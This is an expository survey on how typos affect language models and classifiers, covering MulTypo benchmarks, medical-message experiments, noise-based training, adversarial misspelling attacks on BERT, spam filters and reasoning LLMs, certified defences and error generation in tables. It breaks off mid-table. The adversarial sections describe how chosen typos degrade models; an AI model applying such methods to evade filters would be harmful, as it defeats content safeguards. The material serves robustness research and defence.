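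In a second test, the researchers gave the same instructions to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran it ten times on each sentence. Its judgments also favored MulTypo, by 13.50 to 7.20 in English, and the difference in Arabic was again not significant. The table's caption describes these figures as counts out of ten, but 13.50 is more than ten, so they are probably out of 15 sentences. Ten runs of one model are much less informative than ten people, because the runs share the same biases.

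### Results for 18 open models

Liu and colleagues tested nine sizes of model from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, whose weights anyone can download. The models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Each size was tested as both a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests.

The test covered five tasks. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about a short passage, MMMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, MGSM has school mathematics problems, and Flores200 is a translation test. The typos went into the questions and passages, but not the instructions. Each prompt contained three worked examples, which had typos in the text but correct answers.

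Performance fell as the typo rate rose. The instruction-tuned Qwen models scored just over 50% on Belebele without typos and about 45% at a typo rate of 10%, while their XNLI score barely changed. Their MGSM score fell from about 40% without typos to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Liu and colleagues conclude that typos hurt performance most on tasks that involve reasoning or writing an answer and least on classification.

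That conclusion depends on how one measures the loss, because a model can score 33% on XNLI and 25% on MMMLU by guessing. Between typo rates of 10% and 70%, Gemma 3 4B fell from 53.8% to 38.8% on MGSM and from 55.8% to 43.2% on XNLI. It lost 28% of its MGSM mathematics score, but 56% of its margin over guessing on XNLI and 66% of that margin on MMMLU. For this model at least, classification was not especially robust to high typo rates.

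The results for size have a similar complication. The table shows how much each family's average score fell at a typo rate of 10%, first as a percentage of the score without typos and then in points, which I calculated from the published percentages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
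| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost less than half the percentage of their score that the smallest lost. This was mainly because the larger models started from a higher score, as the number of points lost was almost the same. Larger Qwen models were no more robust than smaller ones on either measure.

Instruction tuning raised the scores but did not make the models more robust. The tuned Gemma models' scores on MGSM dropped from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. This may be partly because they started with higher scores. Putting more worked examples in the prompt didn't narrow the gap between scores with and without typos either.

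The effect varied by language. At a typo rate of 10%, no model family lost more than 6.4% of its score in English, German or French, but Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali and OLMo lost 15.8% in Russian. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the amount of training text and to the script. The evidence for script is mixed, since Gemma lost nothing in Greek, but the Greek average included no mathematics or exam questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the Russian or Bengali average. Small differences mean little, because Gemma's English score rose by about a point when the researchers added typos.

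Translation fits the same pattern. Models translated more reliably from English than into it, and when they translated from English, the typos were in the English text.

The researchers also tested the three sizes of Qwen on 60 problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, in five languages. Accuracy again generally fell as typos increased, with the largest losses in Bengali and Russian. The 8-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than the smaller ones.

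### Realistic and layout-blind typos

The comparison between generators matters more to benchmark builders than the overall losses. Liu and colleagues added typos to the same tasks in English, German, French and Hindi using the layout-blind generator, MulTypo, and edits from WikiTypos, a collection of changes people made to Wikipedia. These are the scores of Gemma 3 4B.

| Task | Layout-blind, 10% | Wikipedia, 10% | MulTypo, 10% | Layout-blind, 70% | Wikipedia, 70% | MulTypo, 70% |
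|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Belebele | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| MMMLU | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| MGSM | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Flores200 | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

MulTypo's errors generally hurt performance less than errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. A separate comparison on Qwen3 4B showed the same tendency. The difference was statistically significant at every typo rate on Belebele and MGSM, only at the 70% rate on translation, and at no rate on XNLI or MMMLU.

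Liu and colleagues suggest that models perform better on realistic typos because their training text contained similar ones. If so, a benchmark made of random edits would underestimate how well a model handles ordinary messages. At a typo rate of 10%, it would underestimate Gemma's accuracy on MGSM by almost 7 points, but the choice of generator would make almost no difference on XNLI or translation. So no single correction factor could convert a score on random edits into an estimate for natural typos.

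The Wikipedia edits don't fit this explanation. People made them, so they should be at least as familiar to a model as MulTypo's simulated typos. Yet at a typo rate of 70%, they lowered scores more than random edits did on four of the five tasks. MulTypo's score is the highest of the three methods in twelve of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate and falls between the other two in only two, although Liu and colleagues write that it generally falls between them.

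One reason may be that some WikiTypos edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which does more damage than a typo. Nobody has separated these edits from the misspellings, so the comparison can't show whether MulTypo's typos are less harmful than real ones.

MulTypo may also lower models' scores less for reasons unrelated to the keyboard. It never changes a first letter or a number. The layout-blind generator is described only as ignoring the layout, so it is unclear whether it follows these two rules. If that generator changes numbers, some of its mathematics problems have a different answer or none. The results are consistent with this, since the gap at 70% is 27 points on MGSM and less than 6 on every other task.

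A fair control would leave the same words and letters unchanged but choose the replacement letters at random. Until someone runs that control, the results show that MulTypo's errors are easier for these models, but not that this is because the errors are realistic.

It is also unclear whether random edits would rank models in the wrong order, which matters more than the exact score to someone choosing a model. Each of the two comparisons used only one model. The best correction method in Agirre and colleagues' experiment stayed the best on genuine errors, but that is a single case.

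### Error rates in real messages

If words average five letters, a typo rate of 10% means one error per 50 letters, or 2% of letters. This is between the error rates that Shi and colleagues' Finnish and Gboard typists left in their text, but both groups copied sentences on phones, while MulTypo models physical keyboards.

By the same calculation, typo rates of 40% and 70% correspond to errors in 8% and 14% of letters. Such text is rare, although the ten Bengali typists in Rahman and colleagues' experiment got 36% of words wrong. The judges in MulTypo's naturalness test found sentences less natural as the typo rate rose. The results at 10% are therefore the most relevant to ordinary use, while the higher rates work better as a stress test.

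*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), a comparison of keyboard and voice input, also bases its typos on the English keyboard layout, and claims that it therefore measures the damage a deployed system receives. But the layout determines only the form of the typos, not how many typos people leave in a message.

### Larger models and other kinds of input

The largest model in the MulTypo experiments has 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much stronger commercial models that many people use. Newer evidence suggests that typos still affect such models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard errors lowered the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o by an average of 8.0 percentage points over four tasks. GPT-5.4, a later model, lost 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with extended reasoning on.

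This is surprising, because a model that reasons at length can work out what the user meant before answering. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 lost 23 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. The GPT-4o results for single tasks are imprecise, because the tests used samples of 100 questions, and an accuracy of 90% on a sample that size has a standard error of 3 points. The tasks and typos also differ from MulTypo's, so the results can't be compared directly with Gemma's loss of about 2 points. But they don't support the idea that newer models have solved the problem.

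Other recent work covers writers and languages that MulTypo leaves out. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) examines typos together with second-language English, since many users' prompts contain both. MulTypo can't generate errors for Chinese, but Liu and colleagues suggest simulating them much as Hu and colleagues did. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) extends such testing to Japanese, which people also type through an input method.

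### Typos in patients' messages

A typo in a patient's message might change the medical advice they receive. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested this by changing patients' messages in nine ways that left the medical facts intact. They added typos or stray spaces, changed all letters to upper or lower case, replaced full stops with exclamation marks, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and swapped or removed the patient's gender.

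The messages came from 61 artificial cancer cases and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered them. Another copy of Llama 3 then recorded whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or using a resource such as a laboratory test.

A language model can give different answers to the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues ran the unaltered messages several times and subtracted this ordinary variation. The table shows the remaining variation, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

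| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 |
| All lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 |
| Stray spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.79 |

The last column covers only the cases for which clinicians had supplied a correct answer, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. Typos made the advice less consistent, but the shift of 0.96 points towards managing at home was not statistically significant. The increase in wrong advice to stay at home was significant but small. Typos also made the models drop advice to see a clinician in an extra 1.90% of cases, but the increase in cases where they wrongly dropped it was not significant.

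MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage for all nine kinds of change. In the paper, figures of that size measure advice that changed in either direction. Averaging the paper's published rows for the nine changes gives a smaller shift towards managing at home, of 3.8 points. Dramatic language had the largest effect.

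The typos were cruder than MulTypo's. The program inserted or replaced letters at a random 3% of positions, without regard to keyboard layout, producing "pastV feWw days" and "somekthing". Gourabathina and colleagues meant the typos to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology. But learners of English leave out articles and confuse verb forms, and people rarely type capitals in the middle of words. The experiment shows that the models' advice is sensitive to small changes in the text, but it provides little evidence of how those patients would fare.

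The researchers also tested diagnosis on about 1,300 cases, some presented as conversations between a patient and a doctor, with language models playing both parts. Typos reduced accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format, while exclamation marks reduced it by 5.2 to 7.6 and capital letters by 6.9 to 8.0. Exclamation marks and capital letters don't change the spelling, so difficulty reading misspelt words can't explain all the losses.

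Doctors might respond to some of the same changes, and a dramatic or uncertain tone could tell them something about the patient. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compares the treatment decisions of models and clinicians when the patient's gender or the style or format of the case changes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of the message study, told MIT News that her group's follow-up work had found models fragile to changes that did not affect clinicians.

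## Artificial misspellings as training data and as attacks

The experiments with MulTypo and with patients' messages used typos only to test models. Training on misspellings can protect a system against accidental mistakes. It works much less well against someone who deliberately chooses misspellings that make the system fail, as spammers do to get past a filter.

### Two translation experiments with opposite results

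In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained systems to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They damaged the source text in five ways.

| Type of error | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two neighbouring inner letters trade places | noise → nosie |
| Middle scramble | All letters but the first and last change order | noise → nisoe |
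| Full scramble | All letters change order | noise → iones |
| Keyboard | A neighbouring key replaces one letter | noise → noide |
| Natural | A misspelling from a table replaces the word | Trotzdem → Trozdem |

Belinkov and Bisk took natural errors from Wikipedia edits for French, from Wikipedia edits and language learners' texts for German, and from essays by non-native speakers for Czech. They replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling with one of its misspellings, chosen at random. This changed about 40% of the words in the French and German test sets and 51% in the Czech one. These are hybrid errors in Sperduti and Moreo's sense.

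The next table shows their German results for a system that builds each word from its letters. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Errors in the training text | Score on clean text | Score on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| Swaps | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Full scrambles | 33.7 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 13.9 |
| Full scrambles and keyboard errors | 32.0 | 15.6 |
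| Natural errors | 25.8 | 34.6 |
| Full scrambles, keyboard and natural errors | 31.3 | 31.6 |

Training on one type of synthetic error protected the system against that type. For example, training on keyboard errors raised its score on them from 6.4 to 33.3. But natural errors had lowered its score by almost 21 points, and training on the best mixture of synthetic errors recovered less than two of those points. Sperduti and Moreo describe a similar result for programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These programs did noticeably worse on types of misspelling missing from their training data.

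The training and test errors came from the same table, so the score of 34.6 after training on natural errors doesn't show how well the system would handle misspellings outside that table. The German table covers only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, and the system could memorize most of them. In line with this, Belinkov and Bisk found that synthetic errors increased the share of test words not seen in training, while natural errors left it about the same as in clean text.

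In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) used the same collection of talks and three languages, with natural errors from much the same sources. They trained their system on text with random edits. Each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced or having two adjacent letters swapped. "Whale" could become "whle", "wxhale", "whalz" or "wahle".

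| Source language | Misspelt words in the test text | Score after clean training | Score after training on random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

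At the highest error rates, training on random edits recovered half of the points lost in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It changed the scores on clean text by less than a point. But the benefit depends heavily on the error rate. When 2.4% of the German words were misspelt, the gain was only 0.2 points, so a service whose users spell well would benefit little.

### Likely reasons for the difference

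Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their success mainly to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic errors did not include. Those errors were swaps, scrambles and keyboard errors, which all leave a word the same length. People often drop letters, so adding deletions and insertions increased coverage of natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of their natural German errors and classed 32% as omissions. Another 34% were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and some of these also change the number of letters.

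Karpukhin and colleagues tested this by leaving out one type of edit at a time. Without deletions, the score on the most heavily misspelt German text fell from 23.3 to 15.0, and without insertions it fell to 18.8. Without swaps it barely changed, falling to 23.1. If the other edits stayed at 10% each, these versions all had the same amount of noise, so the type of edit mattered.

The amount and variety of noise may also have mattered. Belinkov and Bisk damaged every word that was long enough and reused the same damaged text on each pass through the training data. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact and drew new errors on each pass. In their experiment, swapping letters in 10% of words raised the German score on natural errors from 12.5 to 14.0, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's much denser swaps had slightly lowered the German score.

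The two teams also used different kinds of neural network, which could explain part of that contrast. Training one network on Belinkov and Bisk's error types at Karpukhin and colleagues' lower rate would distinguish between these explanations.

Random edits did not help with every kind of irregular writing. On French and English posts from Reddit, they raised the translation score by 0.5 points in one direction and lowered it by 0.5 in the other. These posts contain few spelling mistakes but many new words, foreign terms and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", which random edits would almost never produce. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) describes a generator that instead imitates features of social media text, and reports that it partly recovered the accuracy lost on such text.

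### Evidence from large language models

Large language models have already been trained on a lot of misspelt text from the web, so synthetic errors may help them less. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarizes earlier tests in which GPT-4 handled misspellings better than the other models and almost as well as people.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports an experiment with typos in up to 16 tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. The researchers used only questions that the models answered correctly without typos, so every model started at 100% accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but they still lost some. Using MulTypo, Liu and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently lose fewer points.

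These studies measure how much typos hurt performance, not the effect of training on them, so they leave open whether Karpukhin and colleagues' method would add anything to what a large model has learned from ordinary web text. Most of the research also concerns English, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* points out.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

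Both translation experiments measured performance on errors drawn at random, from a generator or from a table. An attacker doesn't draw at random. To compare the two situations, let ℓ(x', y) be 1 if a system gives the wrong answer to the faulty input x' and 0 if it gives the right answer, y. For a clean input x, the average loss is

L_avg(x) = Σ Q(x' | x) · ℓ(x', y),

where the sum runs over all the faulty versions that the generator can produce. The worst-case loss is

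L_worst(x) = max ℓ(x', y) over all x' in S(x),

where S(x) is the set of versions that the attacker may use. Researchers then take the mean of either quantity over many inputs. Adversarial robustness means having a low worst-case loss.

Suppose a message has 20 words, each with 50 variants one edit away. If the attacker may change only one word, S(x) has 1,000 members. Suppose three of them make a spam filter fail. If Q gives every variant the same probability, the average loss is 0.003, but the worst-case loss is 1 because the attacker needs only one variant that works.

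A test of 100 independent random draws has a (1 − 0.003)^100, or about 74%, chance of missing all three. It takes about 1,000 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. An attacker who can query the filter freely would do better to try each variant once, which is certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts.

Random training has a similar weakness, because the three harmful variants make up only 0.3% of the examples drawn for that message. A more realistic generator can hide the problem. If people never type those three variants by accident, a realistic Q gives them almost no probability, so the average loss is close to zero even though the worst-case loss is still 1.

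If the attacker may change every word, each word has 51 options, including the original. S(x) then grows to 51^20 (about 10^34) versions, which is too many to test one by one.

### Misspellings chosen to fool a classifier

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured how much damage one or two chosen edits can do. Their main task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, very common words, or words of fewer than four letters.

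The one-edit attack tried every allowed change until the classifier gave the wrong answer. The two-edit attack kept the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence, then tried every second edit. This shortcut can miss a pair of edits that would cause an error, so the true worst-case accuracy for two edits may be lower than the reported accuracy.

One edit reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits reduced it to 24.6%. The reviews remained easy to understand. People identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unchanged ones.

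BERT was more vulnerable than a simpler model that looks up whole words and treats every unknown word alike. The simpler model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% with one edit. BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, so almost every misspelling of "beautiful" is a different input, which gives the attacker more inputs to choose from.

Pruthi and colleagues compared several defences. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

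| Defence | No attack | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random edits | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spelling checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognizer, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Word recognizer, second recognizer for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
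| Word recognizer, "a" for unknown words | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Training on random edits made BERT slightly easier to attack. Even training on successful attacks raised accuracy by only about a point when the attacker made one edit, and lowered it when the attacker made two. Both versions of BERT fitted their training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelt other words.

The successful defence is a separate program, the word recognizer, which predicts the intended words and passes them to BERT. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters in between, ignoring their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. It also uses the rest of the sentence to identify the word. When it can't identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with the neutral word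 "a".

The recognizer was trained on random edits, so synthetic errors can help defend against misspellings chosen by an attacker. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that learning to restore the right word works better than learning to classify misspelt reviews. But the recognizer's training data had one error in nearly every eligible word, while BERT's extra training examples had only one edit per review, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task.

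Accuracy on random misspellings turned out to be a poor guide to the best defence. The version with a second recognizer got 6.9% of words wrong when every eligible word contained a random error, while the version that puts in "a" got 10.6% wrong. Yet the less accurate version resisted attacks better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the average share of the attacker's variants that reach the classifier as distinct inputs:

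sensitivity = average of (number of distinct inputs to the classifier / number of variants).

For a classifier like BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when the recognizer left unknown words unchanged, 11.3% when it replaced them with "a", and 14.7% with the second recognizer. Replacing an unknown word with "a" loses information, but it prevents the attacker from choosing among hundreds of misspellings of that word.

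### Chosen typos in language-model reasoning

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar attack on language models that solve problems step by step. Their program finds words that strongly influence the model, tries ordinary typing errors in them, and keeps the version most likely to make the model decline to answer. It repeats this until it has made the desired number of edits. The table compares average accuracy on three sets of reasoning problems with four typos chosen this way and with four random ones.

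| Model | No typos | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Random typos lowered these models' scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points, and deliberately chosen typos lowered them by 8.3 to 11.9. Gan and colleagues report a drop of 6.3 points for Gemma, but their averages give 8.3. The program that chose the typos tried only a sample of the possible ones, so other typos might lower the scores further. For Vicuna, Gan and colleagues reused typos chosen to fool Mistral, which shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the target model's inner workings.

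A later experiment seems to reverse the order. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Natural misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history lowered average accuracy by about 8%, more than typos from Gan and colleagues' published attack set did.

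This doesn't mean that natural errors are worse than the worst chosen ones, because the typos in the attack set were selected against other models and so weren't the most damaging choices for these six. Alavi and colleagues also didn't match the number of errors, since they used a dictionary of misspellings to replace words throughout the problems. The published attack set covers only two of their four sources of problems, so the two averages may not be comparable.

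Alavi and colleagues also asked each model the same question up to 25 times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%, averaged over clean and altered problems, but the gap between clean and misspelt problems remained. Even with 25 answers, natural misspellings typically turned more than 10% of correct results into wrong ones. Voting can cancel out mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a misreading that most attempts share.

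### Bounding the worst case with a closed set

Critics usually complain that confusion sets leave out many real errors, but a fixed list is useful against an attacker because it can exactly define S(x), the set of allowed altered versions of an input x. If each word has a known list of possible replacements, a program can sometimes prove that no combination of them changes the system's answer.

For example, suppose a simple classifier adds up one score per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. "Best" scores 2.0 and its possible replacements score at least 1.2, while "film" scores 0.1 and its replacements score at least −0.3. The total for "best film" can't fall below 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the review stays positive whichever replacements the attacker chooses. For the 20-word message above, this method needs only 1,020 scores instead of 10^34 tests.

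Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). Their attacker could replace any word with one of up to eight words of similar meaning. A network represents each word by a list of numbers, so they recorded the lowest and highest value of each number over all the allowed words. From these ranges they calculated lower and upper limits for every later value in the network, including the final answer. This technique, interval bound propagation, gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss.

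The limit may be too pessimistic, since the lowest values of two numbers may never occur together in a real word. To tighten it, Jia and colleagues included it in the training objective,

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper limit on the worst-case loss),

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case matters.

They tested this on long film reviews, which had a median of 10^31 allowed versions. A search for harmful replacements reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network to 7.9%. Under the same search, a network trained on data with random replacements reached 35.2%, and one trained with the new objective reached 75.0%. They could prove that the network trained with the new objective was right on every allowed version of 74.2% of the reviews, so its worst-case accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. They could prove this for only 0.3% of the reviews with the network trained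 on random replacements.

Training on random replacements worked better on a task with shorter texts, where the attacker had fewer words to change. The best network trained this way was 70.8% accurate under attack, compared with 75.0% for the best one trained with the new objective. But the attacker's search might have missed harmful versions of the texts, and the proof covered at most 7.7% of the examples for the networks trained on random replacements.

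*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) provided a similar guarantee for misspellings instead of whole-word replacements. An attacker could change every word at once by inserting, deleting or replacing one letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as each word's first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules.

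Their defence groups words that an attacker could turn into the same misspelling, such as "at" and "aunt", which can both become "aut". Before the text reaches the classifier, a program replaces every word, misspelt or not, with the most common word in its group. A misspelling that could have come from several words goes to the group of the most common one. This is close to using a confusion set in reverse, since the program removes differences between confusable words instead of introducing them.

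In 66% of film reviews, every allowed misspelling then produced the same input to the classifier. Nearly all other texts produced few enough distinct inputs to test them all, so Jones and colleagues could calculate the worst-case accuracy exactly. The table shows averages over six tasks, in per cent.

| System | Clean text | Under a search attack | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | – |
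| BERT trained on random edits | 83.1 | 12.2 | – |
| BERT with a word recognizer | 78.2 | 35.3 | – |
| BERT with grouped words | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The word recognizer follows Pruthi and colleagues' design, but it did much worse here than in their tests, which allowed only one or two misspelt words per text. A defence that works against one or two typos may fail when every word can contain one.

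### The cost and limits of a guarantee

The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary text. Jones and colleagues' system lost 10.1 points on average and 15.5 on one of the six tasks. The accuracy of Jia and colleagues' network on clean reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long.

Some loss is hard to avoid because one real word can be a misspelling of another. An attacker can turn "friend" into "fiend" by dropping one letter. If the two words share a group, the classifier can't tell them apart even when the writer spelled both correctly. If they are in different groups, the attacker can move the text from one group to the other.

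Grouping also works only when few words overlap. Jia and colleagues considered grouping for their replacements, but linking every word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, put 19,122 of 50,000 words in a single group. That group contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so the grouping would be useless for judging reviews.

The guarantee lowers accuracy on clean text less when the attacker is allowed fewer changes. When the attacker could only rearrange the inner letters of a word, Jones and colleagues' system had 81.4% accuracy both on clean text and in the worst case. Different words rarely share the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, so grouping those that do lost little information. The guarantee does not cover other changes, such as dropping a single letter.

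*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) presents another way to guarantee robustness to word replacements. It makes many copies of a text with random substitutions, combines the system's answers to them, and uses the statistics of those answers to determine whether any allowed replacement could change the combined result. The method needs only the system's outputs, so it works with large models such as BERT, but it still depends on a fixed list of allowed words.

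A simulator such as Typoist can estimate how often a system will fail for ordinary users. If 1,000 simulated typos cause no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate on the simulator's output is below about 0.3%. This doesn't guarantee that no misspelling will cause a failure, and an attacker will look for one that does.

A simulator is also hard to turn into a closed set when one error affects which errors can come next, as with an input method that ranks its candidates by the preceding text. An earlier attack had a similar dependence, since replacing one word could allow or forbid changes to others. Jia and colleagues removed it by defining the allowed replacements from the original sentence alone.

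All these guarantees fail when the input is outside S(x). Jones and colleagues give the example of "th movie as miserable", which drops the last letter of one word and the first letter of another. People make some of these changes by accident, and MulTypo often changes the last letter of a word, which S(x) doesn't allow. Two edits in one word, an added sentence or a paraphrase would also be outside S(x).

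A guarantee based on a list of sound-alikes would cover the disguised company name in Lin and colleagues' Chinese messages only if the altered characters were on the list. Attackers therefore have good reason to look for substitutions the list omits.

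## Generating errors in tables

Most programs that generate errors in text choose which words to corrupt more or less at random. In a table, the choice of cells matters more, because whether a cell is wrong may depend on other cells in its row or on its own correct value.

Programs cause many of these errors. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann give two examples in their paper on *JENGA*, a framework for testing how data errors affect machine-learning models: bugs in data-preparation code and unexpected changes in the format of external data. Such bugs tend to damage every row that meets some condition and leave the rest alone.

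The errors can also be hard to spot. Blank cells and typos are often recognizable from the cell alone, as *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection* (2025) points out. But a salary of 40,000 recorded as 4,000 is still a valid number, and it looks wrong only when compared with the rest of the table.

### Three error mechanisms

Since Donald Rubin's 1976 work on missing data, statisticians have studied where missing values occur. A survey may lack someone's income because a page got lost, because one office left out the question, or because people with high incomes prefer not to state them. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), a web demonstrator for creating and repairing errors in tables, applies Rubin's categories to errors of every kind, including missing values.

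Let X be the clean table, X_ij the value in row i and column j, X_i row i, and X_i,−j row i without column j. The error mask E is a table of the same size, with a 1 for each faulty cell and a 0 for each correct one. The mechanism is the rule that determines the probability of a 1.

- Errors completely at random (ECAR): P(E_ij = 1 | X_i) = P(E_ij = 1). Nothing in the row affects the chance of an error.
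- Errors at random (EAR): P(E_ij = 1 | X_i) = P(E_ij = 1 | X_i,−j), and this probability varies with the other columns. Once they are known, the value itself makes no difference.
- Errors not at random (ENAR): P(E_ij = 1 | X_i) ≠ P(E_ij = 1 | X_i,−j). The value affects the chance of an error even when the other columns are known.

The name "errors at random" (EAR) is misleading, because under EAR every error may come from a single office. The name follows Rubin's term "missing at random".

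In the following invented example, two of six salaries lose their last digit. Under ECAR, a typist occasionally misses the final zero. Under EAR, a faulty import program in the Leeds office cuts it off. Under ENAR, the salary field holds only five digits, so six-figure salaries don't fit. Bold marks the faulty cells.

| Person | Office | True salary | ECAR | EAR | ENAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
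| A | Leeds | 30,000 | 30,000 | **3,000** | 30,000 |
| B | York | 40,000 | **4,000** | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| C | Leeds | 50,000 | 50,000 | **5,000** | 50,000 |
| D | York | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| E | York | 100,000 | **10,000** | 100,000 | **10,000** |
| F | York | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | **14,000** |
| Mean | | 70,000 | 49,000 | 58,000 | 34,000 |
| Mean of the other four if the two cells were blank | | – | 70,000 | 85,000 | 45,000 |

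All three versions have the same number of errors of the same type, yet the mean ranges from 34,000 to 58,000. Under ECAR the mean is 49,000, which is also the average over all 15 pairs of cells the typist could have damaged. An analyst who knew that a third of the salaries had lost a digit could divide the mean by 0.7 and, on average, recover the original 70,000. The same correction would give about 83,000 under EAR and 49,000 under ENAR.

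The effect on the mean salary also depends on the type of error. Under EAR, removing a digit from the Leeds salaries lowers the mean, while leaving them blank raises it because the Leeds staff earn less than the others.

Six rows are too few to reveal the mechanism. The typist could have hit E and F by chance, which would produce exactly the ENAR column.

### Separating place from form in tab_err

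tab_err is a Python library for putting errors into tables, written by calgo-lab, a research group in Berlin. Its user chooses a mechanism, an error type and an error rate for a column. These correspond to the three factors of Q(x' | x): the rate sets how many errors there are, the mechanism sets where they fall, and the type sets what form they take.

The mechanism first draws an error mask, and the type then alters the marked cells. The library returns the faulty table and the mask, which is used to check whether a detector found the right cells. The three choices are independent, so an experimenter can change one and keep the other two fixed, as in the salary table.

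The library has eleven error types. These are some of them, with invented examples.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
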